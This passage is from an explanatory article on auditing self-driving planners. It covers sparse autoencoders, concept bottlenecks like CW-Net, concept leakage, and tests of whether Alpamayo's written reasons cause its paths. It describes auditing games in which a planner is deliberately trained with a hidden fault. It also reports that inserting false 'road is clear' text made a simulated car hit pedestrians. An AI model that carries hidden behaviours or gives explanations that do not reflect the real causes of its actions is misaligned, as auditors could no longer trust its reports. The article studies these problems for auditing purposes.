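With the larger training set, ordinary SAEs explained 68% of the variance on average, and the new blocks explained 75%. No method in the main comparison explained more than 57% for changes in the activations from one moment to the next. A planner has to react to movement, so the unexplained part could matter a great deal.

The team then checked the labels more systematically than by looking at the most active scenes. They used automatic tools to mark the roads, vehicles and traffic lights in 300 images, and searched for the block that best matched each category. They scored the match on separate drives with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. In the version trained on fewer scenes, the best blocks averaged 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights are small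 compared with the image regions that the method works on, which partly explains the low score. A simple classifier using all the blocks together distinguished red from green lights with 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor looking for a single "red light" feature in these models would probably not find a usable one.

Next, the team tried to prevent collisions by changing a few blocks. They chose 16 cases, eight from each of two models, in which the model planned a path that would cause a collision in simulation. For each case, they started from blocks that matched cars or roads, tried different strengths, directions, image regions and combinations, and kept the edit that worked best. In the run used to choose them, 15 of the edits prevented the collision. The team then repeated each test twice with new random noise. Eleven edits prevented the collision in all three runs,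 and six of those also passed every other check in all three, including staying on the road and not braking too harshly.

These 16 cases are demonstrations on selected scenes and don't establish a success rate. All of them come from the data used to train the blocks, and the repeated runs used the same scenes. In one case, the team prevented a crash into a box truck by adding a direction within a block associated with cars, while three random directions in the same block didn't prevent it. But the team had chosen the successful direction because it made the model slow down on another scene, so it is unsurprising that it did so again. The edit also worked when the team applied it away from the truck, so the model didn't need to detect the truck better to avoid it. In another case, the team removed a block associated with roads, but one of three random alternatives also worked.

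The edits were also very large, at more than ten times the size of the original activations in the box-truck case and 2.5 times their size in the road case. Such values may be far from anything that occurs in normal driving. If so, the network's response to them is weak evidence of what the block does at ordinary strength. Unlike in the GTRS experiment, reconstruction errors could not have caused the effect, because Tao and colleagues added only the intended change to the original activations and kept the part that the blocks could not reconstruct.

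### What the features leave out

In all three studies, the researchers labelled only some of the features. An audit would need to know what the rest do, because one of them could be a dangerous shortcut. Before clustering, Gagvani and colleagues set aside 125 features that were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too rarely for reliable correlations. That is sensible for finding common patterns, but hazards such as a child running into the road are also rare, so a feature that responds to one could easily be among those 125.

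An SAE may miss rare features entirely. This is hard to check in driving because no one has a list of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k type recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. The reconstruction loss rewards an SAE for representing common features, much as the imitation loss rewards a policy for handling ordinary driving.

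Features that are easy to label may not be real either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how easy their features are to interpret, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did equally well at editing specific facts in the model. Saliency maps likewise looked convincing even after researchers had randomised the network's weights. Researchers could easily run the same control on a driving planner by training a partly random SAE, asking people to label its features without telling them it is partly random, and checking whether the labels are any less convincing than those for a fully trained SAE. Gagvani and colleagues used a randomly initialised encoder only to check their ranking correction, where it did slightly worse (2.86% against 3.44%).

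An SAE also covers only the layer where researchers place it. Panda and colleagues, who painted objects out of camera images for Alpamayo 1, compared the model's activations with and without each object. They did this at the last position of the language model, where it hands over to the part that produces the trajectory. For 16.9% of the removed objects, the activations there changed by less than the median, but the accuracy of the path changed by more than the median. They suggest that some of the objects' influence bypasses this position.

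That figure is hard to interpret because splitting both measurements at the median would put about 25% of objects in this group even if the measurements were unrelated. Random variation between trajectories, which was large in these tests, could also produce a shift with no internal cause. Even so, an auditor who inspects only one position in a large model could miss information that reaches the trajectory by another route. Panda and colleagues also tried a standard tool that translates a language model's activations into words at each layer, but its output gave no coherent sign of which object they had removed. They conclude that models combining vision, language and driving need their own tools.

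The planners in these studies are research models, and most have been published. An auditor of a commercial system would need its weights and a large set of recorded activations. Retraining the SAE may produce different features even when the planner is the same. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs depended strongly on their settings and random starting values. An auditor therefore can't simply reuse the list of labelled features from one software release for the next.

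### Testing the method with a planted fault

None of the three SAE studies tests whether the method can find a fault that the researchers don't already know about. Such tests exist for language models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it with and without a given tool to measure how much the tool helps. *AuditBench* (2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator and includes SAEs among its tools.

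In a driving version, one team could train a planner to run red lights whenever it is behind a bus, and mix it with normal planners that score equally well on NAVSIM. Some auditors would get only recorded scenes and an image editor, while others would also get the weights and an SAE. If the second group found the fault more often, or with fewer tests, the SAE would have proved useful. False alarms on the normal planners would also matter, because an authority should not reject good systems.

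Success in such a game would not guarantee success on real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary considerably with how a team implants the behaviour, and that it's unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A fault added by brief extra training may be easier to find in the network than a shortcut learned gradually from millions of ordinary driving examples.

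Driving researchers can avoid part of this problem because other methods have already confirmed natural faults in some planners. TransFuser cuts corners to reach the next target point, and some cloned policies stay stopped after a red light. Researchers could give these planners to auditors who don't know about the faults and see whether they can use the features to find them.

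## Can a planner be made to decide through named concepts?

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers name features only after training, and the names remain guesses. Engineers can instead choose the names first and train the network to output them. Some planners output a list of detected cars, and others output a score for a concept such as "close to cyclist". An auditor can read these outputs without further tools, but still has to check whether they affect the planned path.

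### Readable outputs beside the planner

UniAD, one of the camera-based planners in the open-loop comparisons, has unusually many readable outputs. Hu, Yang and colleagues trained it to track road users, map the road, forecast where each road user will go and predict which patches of ground they will occupy (*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023). The parts of the network pass each other queries, which are learned lists of numbers. One part can turn a query into a box around a car for people to look at, but the next part receives the query rather than the box.

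The planner combines the query for the car itself with the route command, adds information from a grid of features that covers the surroundings as seen from above, and computes a path τ̂. A readable output enters only after that, when a final step replaces τ̂ with the path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs · Σ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

Here Ôₜ is the predicted map of occupied ground at time t, and D is a penalty that grows as the path gets closer to that ground. The first term keeps the new path near the original one. An engineer can see exactly how the occupancy map moved the path. But in the earlier comparison, UniAD's paths went over the road edge more often with this optional step, so a team might well leave it out.

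In the red-light example, the occupancy map could explain the gap the planner leaves behind the car in front. It could not explain a stop at an empty junction, because none of UniAD's readable outputs covers traffic lights. Any response to the light would have to come through the queries and the grid.

*PARA-Drive* (2024) compares ways of connecting the mapping, forecasting and planning parts of a driving system. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues found that a planner could match the best published results on nuScenes with only the grid of features and a route command as input. In their own design, the mapping and forecasting parts run alongside the planner with no connection to it, so the planner doesn't use the map to produce its path. They point out that engineers can switch these parts off to make the system faster.

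Weng and colleagues nevertheless describe the design as interpretable. The readable outputs and the path come from the same features, and training the extra parts also influences the planner. Without the mapping part, the planned paths sometimes left the lane or the road, even where the usual error and collision figures were no worse. But a planner can have an accurate map and not use it, as TransFuser did when it cut across a bend.

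Other planners do take the readable outputs as input. Weng and colleagues give OccNet as an example. But this design can lose information. If a detector reports only objects it is at least 50% sure of, a planner that receives only this list cannot slow down for a half-hidden pedestrian the detector is 40% sure of.

Engineers can also use named concepts only during training. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to label parts of each training image with names such as road, vehicle and sky. The planner learned to subtract activations linked to sky, vegetation and buildings, and the team discarded the labelling program before the planner drove. This raised the extended NAVSIM scores of all six planners tested by 0.31 to 1.01 points out of 100. Blanking the background did not help, because earlier layers had already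 mixed information from the whole image into every part of it. An auditor therefore can't assume that the activations at a car's position describe only the car.

### A concept layer in front of the decision

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from scores for readable concepts. One part of the network turns the input x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and another part computes the answer from those scores, ŷ = f(ĉ).

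The best-known attempt to do this in a real car is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and the journal Nature published a later version in September 2026. The team started with an existing planner that had learned its reward from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. In outline, this planner turns the scene s and each candidate path τ into activations h(s, τ), and its last layer R converts them into a reward:

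r(τ) = R(h(s, τ))

The car then follows the path with the highest reward. CW-Net removes R and puts two new layers in its place, while the weights of all the earlier layers stay frozen:

c(τ) = C(h(s, τ))

r′(τ) = R′(c(τ))

C is a classifier that scores each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and R′ computes the reward from these scores. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples. They also designed CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions.

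Suppose R′ adds up the scores with fixed weights, and "approaching stopped vehicle" has a weight of −4. If its score is 0.9 for a path that keeps the current speed and 0.2 for a path that brakes, this concept gives the braking path an advantage of 2.8. An engineer could read that number from a log. They could also set both scores to zero and check whether the car would still brake. Editing UniAD's boxes wouldn't change its plan, because its planner doesn't receive them.

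Concept layers could make driving worse by discarding useful information. Kenny and colleagues checked for this on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark for planners. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

CW-Net and the original planner have similar average scores, but they may still make different decisions and fail in different scenes. The concept scores are part of CW-Net, so they explain its decisions and not necessarily the original planner's. If a manufacturer used CW-Net only during development and sold cars with the original reward layer, an auditor would have to check how often the two planners choose different paths.

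### Parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. Tomov describes the planner they used as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

For the test with parked vehicles, the team used a parallel variant of CW-Net, which keeps the original reward layer and places the concept classifier beside it. The path depends on R(h) while the display shows C(h), so the concept scores, like UniAD's boxes, have no effect on the driving. This test therefore can't support the claim that the car acts on its named concepts.

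In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Tomov attributes this error to the planner's training data.

Removing the cone was a counterfactual edit on a real track, and it showed that the car would stop without a cone. The evidence for the phantom vehicle is weaker because it consists only of the concept score. Rerunning the same scene with that score set to zero would be a direct test. If the planner then drove on, the score was responsible for the stop.

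Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case because the part of the planner that generates candidate paths had caused the stop. If every candidate path ends in a stop, the reward layer has to choose a path that stops, whatever the concept scores are. CW-Net explains how the planner ranks its candidate paths, but not why it generated them.

The cyclist test matters most for audits. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to them. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed low, and the driver became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Rule-based backup systems had overridden those paths and stopped the car.

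The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. This is also why the classifier's bicycle concept has a precision of 0.00 in the preprint, meaning that it never correctly reported a bicycle. The classifier works from the planner's activations, which contained little or nothing about cyclists, so its low score accurately reflected the planner's information even though a cyclist was present.

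This system would have scored perfectly on a road test that recorded only whether the car stopped. That result would have been good evidence about the whole car under those conditions, but not evidence that the planner could deal with cyclists.

An auditor could have found this fault without a concept layer. A list of the planner's inputs would have shown that cyclists were missing, and a log comparing planned paths with the paths the car followed would have shown the overrides. CW-Net's advantage was that it warned the safety driver during the drive. A planner that receives cyclists but has learned to ignore them would be a harder test. Its activations might still contain the cyclist, so the classifier could correctly report "close to cyclist" even though the score had almost no effect on the reward. The auditor would have to check the concept's weight as well as its score.

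### Predicting the car from its concepts

The track tests covered only a few situations, so the team also ran online studies. The preprint reports one with 120 participants. According to The Rundown, the Nature version includes one study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 participants who passed attention checks. The 99-participant study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants who saw the concepts got better at predicting the car's behaviour, including during surprising events.

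MIT News reports that the studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas. A person drove the car in the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so the concept scores did not influence how it moved. That study can show that concepts help people anticipate what a car will do, but not that the concepts caused the car's behavior.

An explanation can predict a planner's decisions well without being faithful to their cause, just as the dashboard light in the thought experiment about causal confusion predicts braking without causing it. Better predictions help a safety driver, who has to know when to take over, but an auditor needs to know what causes the decisions to work out what will happen in untested situations.

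Even for safety drivers, the benefit remains uncertain, and nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. The Rundown reports that the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

### Testing the word "faithful"

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful and writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The team's own tests show that this isn't always true of the car. In the cyclist test, the car braked because a backup system overrode the planner. In the case the team dropped, it stopped because of the candidate paths.

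The narrower claim, that the planner ranks its candidate paths by their concept scores, is true of the main version of CW-Net by construction. This guarantees that the scores affect the decision, but not that they track the concepts they are named after. In the preprint, the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54% and a precision of 23%. Precision is the share of a concept's detections that the labels confirm, so on average about three in four detections were false alarms. Low precision is common for concepts that rarely occur, even when the classifier gives them higher scores in scenes where they are present. Still, a display with that many false alarms is a poor guide to what is on the road.

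Scores can also carry information that their names don't convey, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "near a crosswalk" is 0.9 when the traffic light above the crosswalk is red and 0.7 when it is green. Both scores round to "yes", but the reward layer receives the exact score and can learn to stop whenever it exceeds 0.8. The display would suggest that the car stopped for the crosswalk, when it had stopped for the light.

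*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty about the decision y, c is the yes-or-no version of the concepts, and ĉ is their exact scores. If red and green lights are equally common in the crosswalk example and the car stops only for red, knowing only that the concept is "yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the car will stop. Knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

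*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. Its example is a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it classify people as male. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that leak by different amounts but have similar accuracy on both the concepts and the final answer. So good accuracy figures from a manufacturer would not rule out leakage.

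How engineers train the two parts affects leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes training the final part on the true concept labels, training it on the scores of a finished classifier, and training both parts together. Training both together adjusts the scores to help the final part as well as to match the labels, which is an obvious source of leakage. But leakage also occurs when engineers train the classifier first, if the final part receives exact scores.

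CW-Net's figures give some reason to suspect leakage. The planner drives almost as well as leading planners, which is surprising if it decides only through concept scores that are often wrong about the scene. The exact scores may carry much of the information in the original activations. Alternatively, most of the candidate paths may be acceptable, so that a crude ranking is good enough for the benchmark. The 54% and 23% figures come from the preprint. The classifier in the Nature version may be better, though The Rundown reports that its validation results also contain classification errors.

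Leakage would also change how we should interpret the cone test. In the training data, cars approaching a stopped vehicle usually slow down, so the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" could have come to represent something closer to "a place to stop", whatever the reason. In that case, the display mislabeled what made the planner stop, and the planner was not representing a phantom vehicle.

Engineers could help test whether a planner decides through its named concepts by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer and measuring how much the driving gets worse. A large drop in driving performance would show that the planner needs the exact scores, but not what information they carry, since a score of 0.6 may legitimately mean that the presence of a cyclist is less certain than it is at 0.9.

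The other experiment follows *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which retrains each model with shuffled concept labels that are unrelated to the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% when there are ten kinds of object. One of the tested designs leaked strongly because its final part used continuous concept activations. If a CW-Net trained on shuffled labels drove about as well as one trained on the real labels, CW-Net's driving would depend little on what its concepts are named.

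A model can get a low leakage score by ignoring its concepts, so the score alone would not show that a planner decides through them. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage as the share of information about the answer in a predicted concept minus the share in the true concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this score for four designs, including 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts did not have to carry extra information about the answer. A driving planner with a similar bypass could predict concepts accurately and with little leakage without using them in its decisions.

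### Policies made of rules

Leakage is impossible if the policy consists of yes-or-no conditions and written rules. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi and Fallah, 2023) took this approach, using a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program chose from up to 43 conditions for each rule, such as whether there is a car to the right or whether the car in front is slower. It found ten rules for driving on a highway. One rule is to brake if there is a slower car in front and the distance to it is not safe.

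Under the other two speed rules, the car reaches its desired speed if nothing is in front, and matches the speed of the car in front if the distance is safe. An auditor can find a gap in the three rules by reading them, since none applies if the car in front is too close but not slower. The system has other hand-written rules that may cover this case, and the auditor could look them up. Finding such a gap in a neural network would require testing it in the right situation.

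Sharifi and Fallah tested the rules on recorded traffic from German highways, in 50 drives of 2.1 kilometres in each direction. The rules caused no collisions. A small neural network, trained on more than 160,000 examples of human driving in one direction, had 6 collisions in that direction and 8 in the other. It changed lanes 3 or 4 times in each direction, compared with about 40 for the rules, and drove about 7 kilometres per hour slower.

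These results don't show that readable rules drive better than neural networks in general. The network had only three layers and received its car's speed and the positions of the surrounding cars, but not their relative speeds, which several of the rules depend on. Sharifi and Fallah made up about 1,000 situations for each rule and labelled them from their own knowledge of driving, so the rules didn't come from recorded drivers. The later journal article, *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), also uses synthetic training data but adds tests on a second set of recorded traffic.

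The method's main drawback is that it depends on carefully chosen examples. Human drivers are inconsistent, and Sharifi and Fallah concede that their rule-finding program handles mislabelled examples poorly. Each new rule also needs its own examples and its own list of possible conditions. Ten rules cover following and lane changes on a highway, but none covers traffic lights, and city driving would need many more. The highway recordings gave the exact position of every car, whereas in a real car a neural network would have to judge from camera images whether a condition holds, such as whether the lane to the right is free. An auditor could read the rule but would still need to know how often that network is wrong.

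A readable formula can be learned directly from human drivers, but the results so far are crude. *NOVA* searched more than 10,000 candidate formulas for one that predicts how drivers on two American highways speed up and slow down behind another car, using about 4.8 million observations. The best compact formula has two terms and explains 15.6% of the variance in acceleration, more than the best earlier formula of this kind. Some of the remaining variance is measurement noise or differences between drivers, which no model could predict from the same inputs. Measuring how much accuracy the formula loses by being short would require comparing it with a neural network trained on the same observations.

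## Does a written explanation say why the car acted?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) like Alpamayo explains its driving in ordinary sentences, such as "slow down for the red light", instead of rules or concept scores. Anyone can read these sentences, and they can cover things that no engineer put on a list of concepts. But the model learns both to drive and to write explanations from examples, and the path it plans doesn't have to depend on the explanation it writes.

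Wayve took an early step in this direction with LINGO, whose first version, in 2023, commented on driving without controlling the car. LINGO-2, in 2024, both drove and commented. Outside researchers have been able to test the idea more closely on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models because NVIDIA released the weights.

### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

Recordings of human driving don't include the drivers' reasons, so NVIDIA added reasons afterwards. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the resulting "Chain of Causation" dataset has 700,000 video segments. People label or check about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

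A labeller starts from a moment about half a second before the driver changed behaviour. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list what might influence the driver. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed set of 15, and write a sentence that links the decision to items already on their list. This order keeps them from citing a pedestrian who only appears later.

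The labels are guesses by other people, or by another model, about why the driver acted. They also follow conventions about which cause to name. If a car is queuing at a red light behind a stopped car, the convention is to name the stopped car because it is the more immediate cause. A model trained on such labels might write "slow down for the car ahead" even if its path depends on the light.

When Alpamayo drives, a language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short sentence. It keeps its intermediate results for every image and word in memory. A second network, the trajectory decoder, reads this memory. It starts with random values for acceleration and curvature, a₀, and improves them in small steps:

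a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ · v(a_t, o, r)

Here o stands for the images and motion, r for the written reason, and v for the correction the decoder has learned to make. With five steps of δ = 0.2, the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for writing the reason. The reason can influence the path because the decoder receives r, but the decoder also receives o, so it can plan a path without using the reason.

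NVIDIA first trains the model to imitate both the labels and the human paths, then fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning. For one of the rewards, a large reasoning model grades each written reason from 0 to 5 against the label. When NVIDIA trained a small version with this reward alone, its reasons matched the labels better (the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5), but its paths matched its reasons less well (agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.53).

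The team therefore added a consistency reward. A program translates the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. With both rewards, agreement rose to 0.85, and the path's average error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

The consistency reward checks only the action part of the sentence. A model that writes "stop for the pedestrian" but stops because of a red light gets the full reward. So does a model that has learned to describe the path it would have taken anyway.

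Training on written reasons seems to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the version trained with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained on paths alone. That is a good argument for training on reasons, but the text could help the model learn better features without explaining any particular decision.

### Three properties of an explanation

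A written reason can be true of the scene and match the car's path without causing that path. Suppose a car brakes at a red light and outputs "slow down for the red light". The sentence is true and matches the braking. To find out whether it also caused the braking, a tester has to change the sentence, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes.

A sentence that fails this last test could still be faithful. If the red light in the image separately causes both the braking and the sentence, the sentence can correctly name the cause of the braking without affecting it. A sentence that influences the path may also give the wrong reason, since the car might respond to the words "slow down" and ignore the reason that follows.

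### Is the text true of the scene?

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They searched its written explanations for keywords and compared them with automatic labels of the objects in the scene. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of 35.3% for naming the right objects and 49.6% for stating an action that matches the path. Only the first score compares the explanation with the scene.

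The object score divides the number of mentioned objects that are really there by the number of objects that are either mentioned or nearby. If there is a car ahead, another in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, the sentence "slow down for the car ahead" scores one out of three. Yet NVIDIA trained the model to write sentences like this, which name only what matters to the decision.

The same problem affects the 94 runs, a third of the total, in which the text left out a nearby pedestrian. "Nearby" meant up to 30 metres in front of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side. Some of these omissions may be dangerous, but many of the pedestrians were probably irrelevant. The rate of invented objects, 8.9%, is easier to interpret.

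*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by Uber's self-driving group, uses scenes built in the CARLA simulator that each contain a single critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, so it's clear which feature is relevant. It compares the Alpamayo models with ORION, a VLA that answers three questions about the scene before it plans. With a pedestrian in the lane, ORION's text included invented objects in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 17% to 19%. Within ten metres of a red light, when the models mentioned the light, ORION gave the right colour in 54% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 87%, although ORION, unlike Alpamayo 1.5, was trained on images from CARLA.

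### Does the text match the path?

Mayumu and colleagues report an average consistency of 48.3% between Alpamayo-R1's stated actions and its paths. The paths always matched when the stated action was to keep the lane or move slightly within it, but in 37.9% of the cases where the stated action was to stop, the path didn't end in a stop. It isn't clear why the average is so low, since every action with its own reported rate scored at least 62%, and they count 78 mismatches in 300 runs.

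The test for stopping is also strict. The planned speed has to fall below half a metre per second by the end of the path, about six seconds ahead. A car travelling at 12 metres per second that brakes gently for a distant light, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs eight seconds to stop. The test would count its truthful explanation, "stop for the red light", as a mismatch.

This study provides little evidence about NVIDIA's consistency reward because, according to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, and reinforcement learning came with Alpamayo 1.5.

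But Manalu and colleagues found a mismatch in the later model too. They selected scenes in which the text described an upcoming move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. On the same set of recordings, the path from AutoVLA, another driving VLA, did so in 66 of 74 scenes.

For Alpamayo, many of these moves are small shifts within the lane, such as to pass a parked truck. On a road that bends gently left, a car that shifts half a metre to the right still ends up left of its initial heading. The bend may therefore determine the result more often than the shift does. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would remove this problem.

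Timing can also make text and path disagree. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with a stopped car in the lane, Alpamayo 1.5's text and speed agreed in only 13% of cases at 10 to 20 metres from the car, because the model had braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down. ORION's text and speed agreed in 92% of the same cases, and it had the highest agreement in most other scenes, so its explanations look more trustworthy than Alpamayo's on this measure.

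### Does changing the text change the path?

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the models' reasons with reasons of their own and changed nothing else. To check the method, they first reinserted each model's original text, which left Alpamayo's path unchanged and altered ORION's by less than two millimetres.

ORION responded to the text, but not to its meaning. On an empty street, the team inserted text stating that the light was red and that the car should slow down and stop. ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. Text about a pedestrian in the lane also made it drive faster.

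The team also took one of ORION's own explanations that had made it brake and inserted it at every step. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.43 metres on average. Inserting the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres. The high agreement between ORION's text and path must therefore come mostly from both depending on the same images.

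Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed in the direction the text described. On the empty street, "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and the same sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These differences add up when the model drives, because each new plan starts from a slower car. After 5.9 seconds with the text about the stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

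The team also put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for another car blocking the lane. A model that acts on its written reasons can therefore act on errors in them.

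*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5, calling its reasons "functionally decorative". The team used one nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model's path looked the same with all five, even when the team hid the camera images and the car's past motion, which should have left the text as the main source of information.

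Manalu and colleagues edited the text in 349 recorded driving events by reversing the stated decision, negating it, or replacing it with one from another scene. Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so they also measured the effect of paraphrasing each reason. For Alpamayo 1.5, the three kinds of edit moved the path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That difference is 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking all the cameras. Reversing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, which is consistent with the Uber result.

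### Why the tests of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

| | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | One nuScenes scene | Two empty routes in CARLA | 349 events in Alpamayo's own format |
| New text | Five contradictory reasons | Reasons to stop or accelerate | Decision reversed, negated or swapped |
| Measure | Paths compared by eye | Distance planned for 2 seconds | Average shift beyond that of a paraphrase |
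| Result | No visible effect | About 0.35 m shorter with "stop" | 0.48 to 0.64 m |

The findings conflict partly because of the size of the shift. A shift of a third of a metre is clear in an average over hundreds of steps, but hard to see in a drawing of one path that may be tens of metres long. The same shift, repeated at every step of a drive, puts the car 20 metres behind. So one team could see no effect in a single plan while another measured a strong one.

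Alpamayo learned from real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence than it would have on a real road. They treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. The nuScenes images come from real cameras, and Alpamayo 1.5's paths had the fourth-lowest average error of the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested on them. Its vision may therefore have worked well enough that the text had less influence on the path, which would fit Chembu and colleagues' result.

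The hardest result to explain is that the inserted text had no effect on Alpamayo even without images or past motion. The decoder may fall back on a standard path when its usual inputs are missing, or the text may never have reached it. The general approach can work, since the test detected an effect in a second model, OpenREAD, once the images were hidden. But the paper describes no check that the text reached Alpamayo's decoder, whereas Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that their method reproduced the decoder's input exactly.

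The study by Manalu and colleagues deserves the most weight because it used many real scenes in the format the model was trained on and controlled for wording. It supports the view that the text influences Alpamayo 1.5's path, but much less than the cameras do.

It also reports that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason moved the path only half a centimetre further than paraphrasing it did. A wrong reason can push the path off course, but the model's own reason seems to give the decoder little that it can't get from the images.

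None of these experiments tests the stated cause, which is the part of the sentence that an auditor most wants to rely on. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the stationary car" shortened the path by nearly the same amount, as we would expect if the decoder responded mainly to the word "stop". The edits by Manalu and colleagues also targeted the decision. In the red-light scene, an auditor could change only the cause, from "stop for the red light" to "stop for the car ahead". If the path stayed the same in many such scenes, the stated cause would have no influence of its own.

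### Do the text and the path follow the same cause?

The stated cause could still be correct without influencing the path, and testing this requires editing the images. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the team removed the truck, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The truck can't have been the main cause of that path. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

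Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, looked for the same weakness in general vision-language models. They trained several of these models on videos of accidents and near-accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model first had to write a counterfactual saying whether the accident would have happened without its cause.

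The researchers then hid one part of the scene in the moments before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. For one model trained to write counterfactuals, the decision changed in 52.4% of cases when they hid the object that caused the accident, 54.6% when they hid an irrelevant object and 51.9% when they hid a random patch of background. Without the counterfactual step, all three figures were about 46%. People given the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden.

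If hiding the cause affects the decision no more than hiding a patch of wall, a written reason that names the cause can't accurately explain the decision. The high rates for random patches also suggest that the decisions are generally unstable. These were small models that chose between three actions and didn't plan paths, so the numbers may not apply to Alpamayo.

Writing counterfactuals changed how these models behaved. On ordinary videos with no accident, the same model wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, up from 25% without the counterfactual step. On accident videos, this extra caution could be mistaken for a better understanding of danger.

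### Changed reasons as a warning

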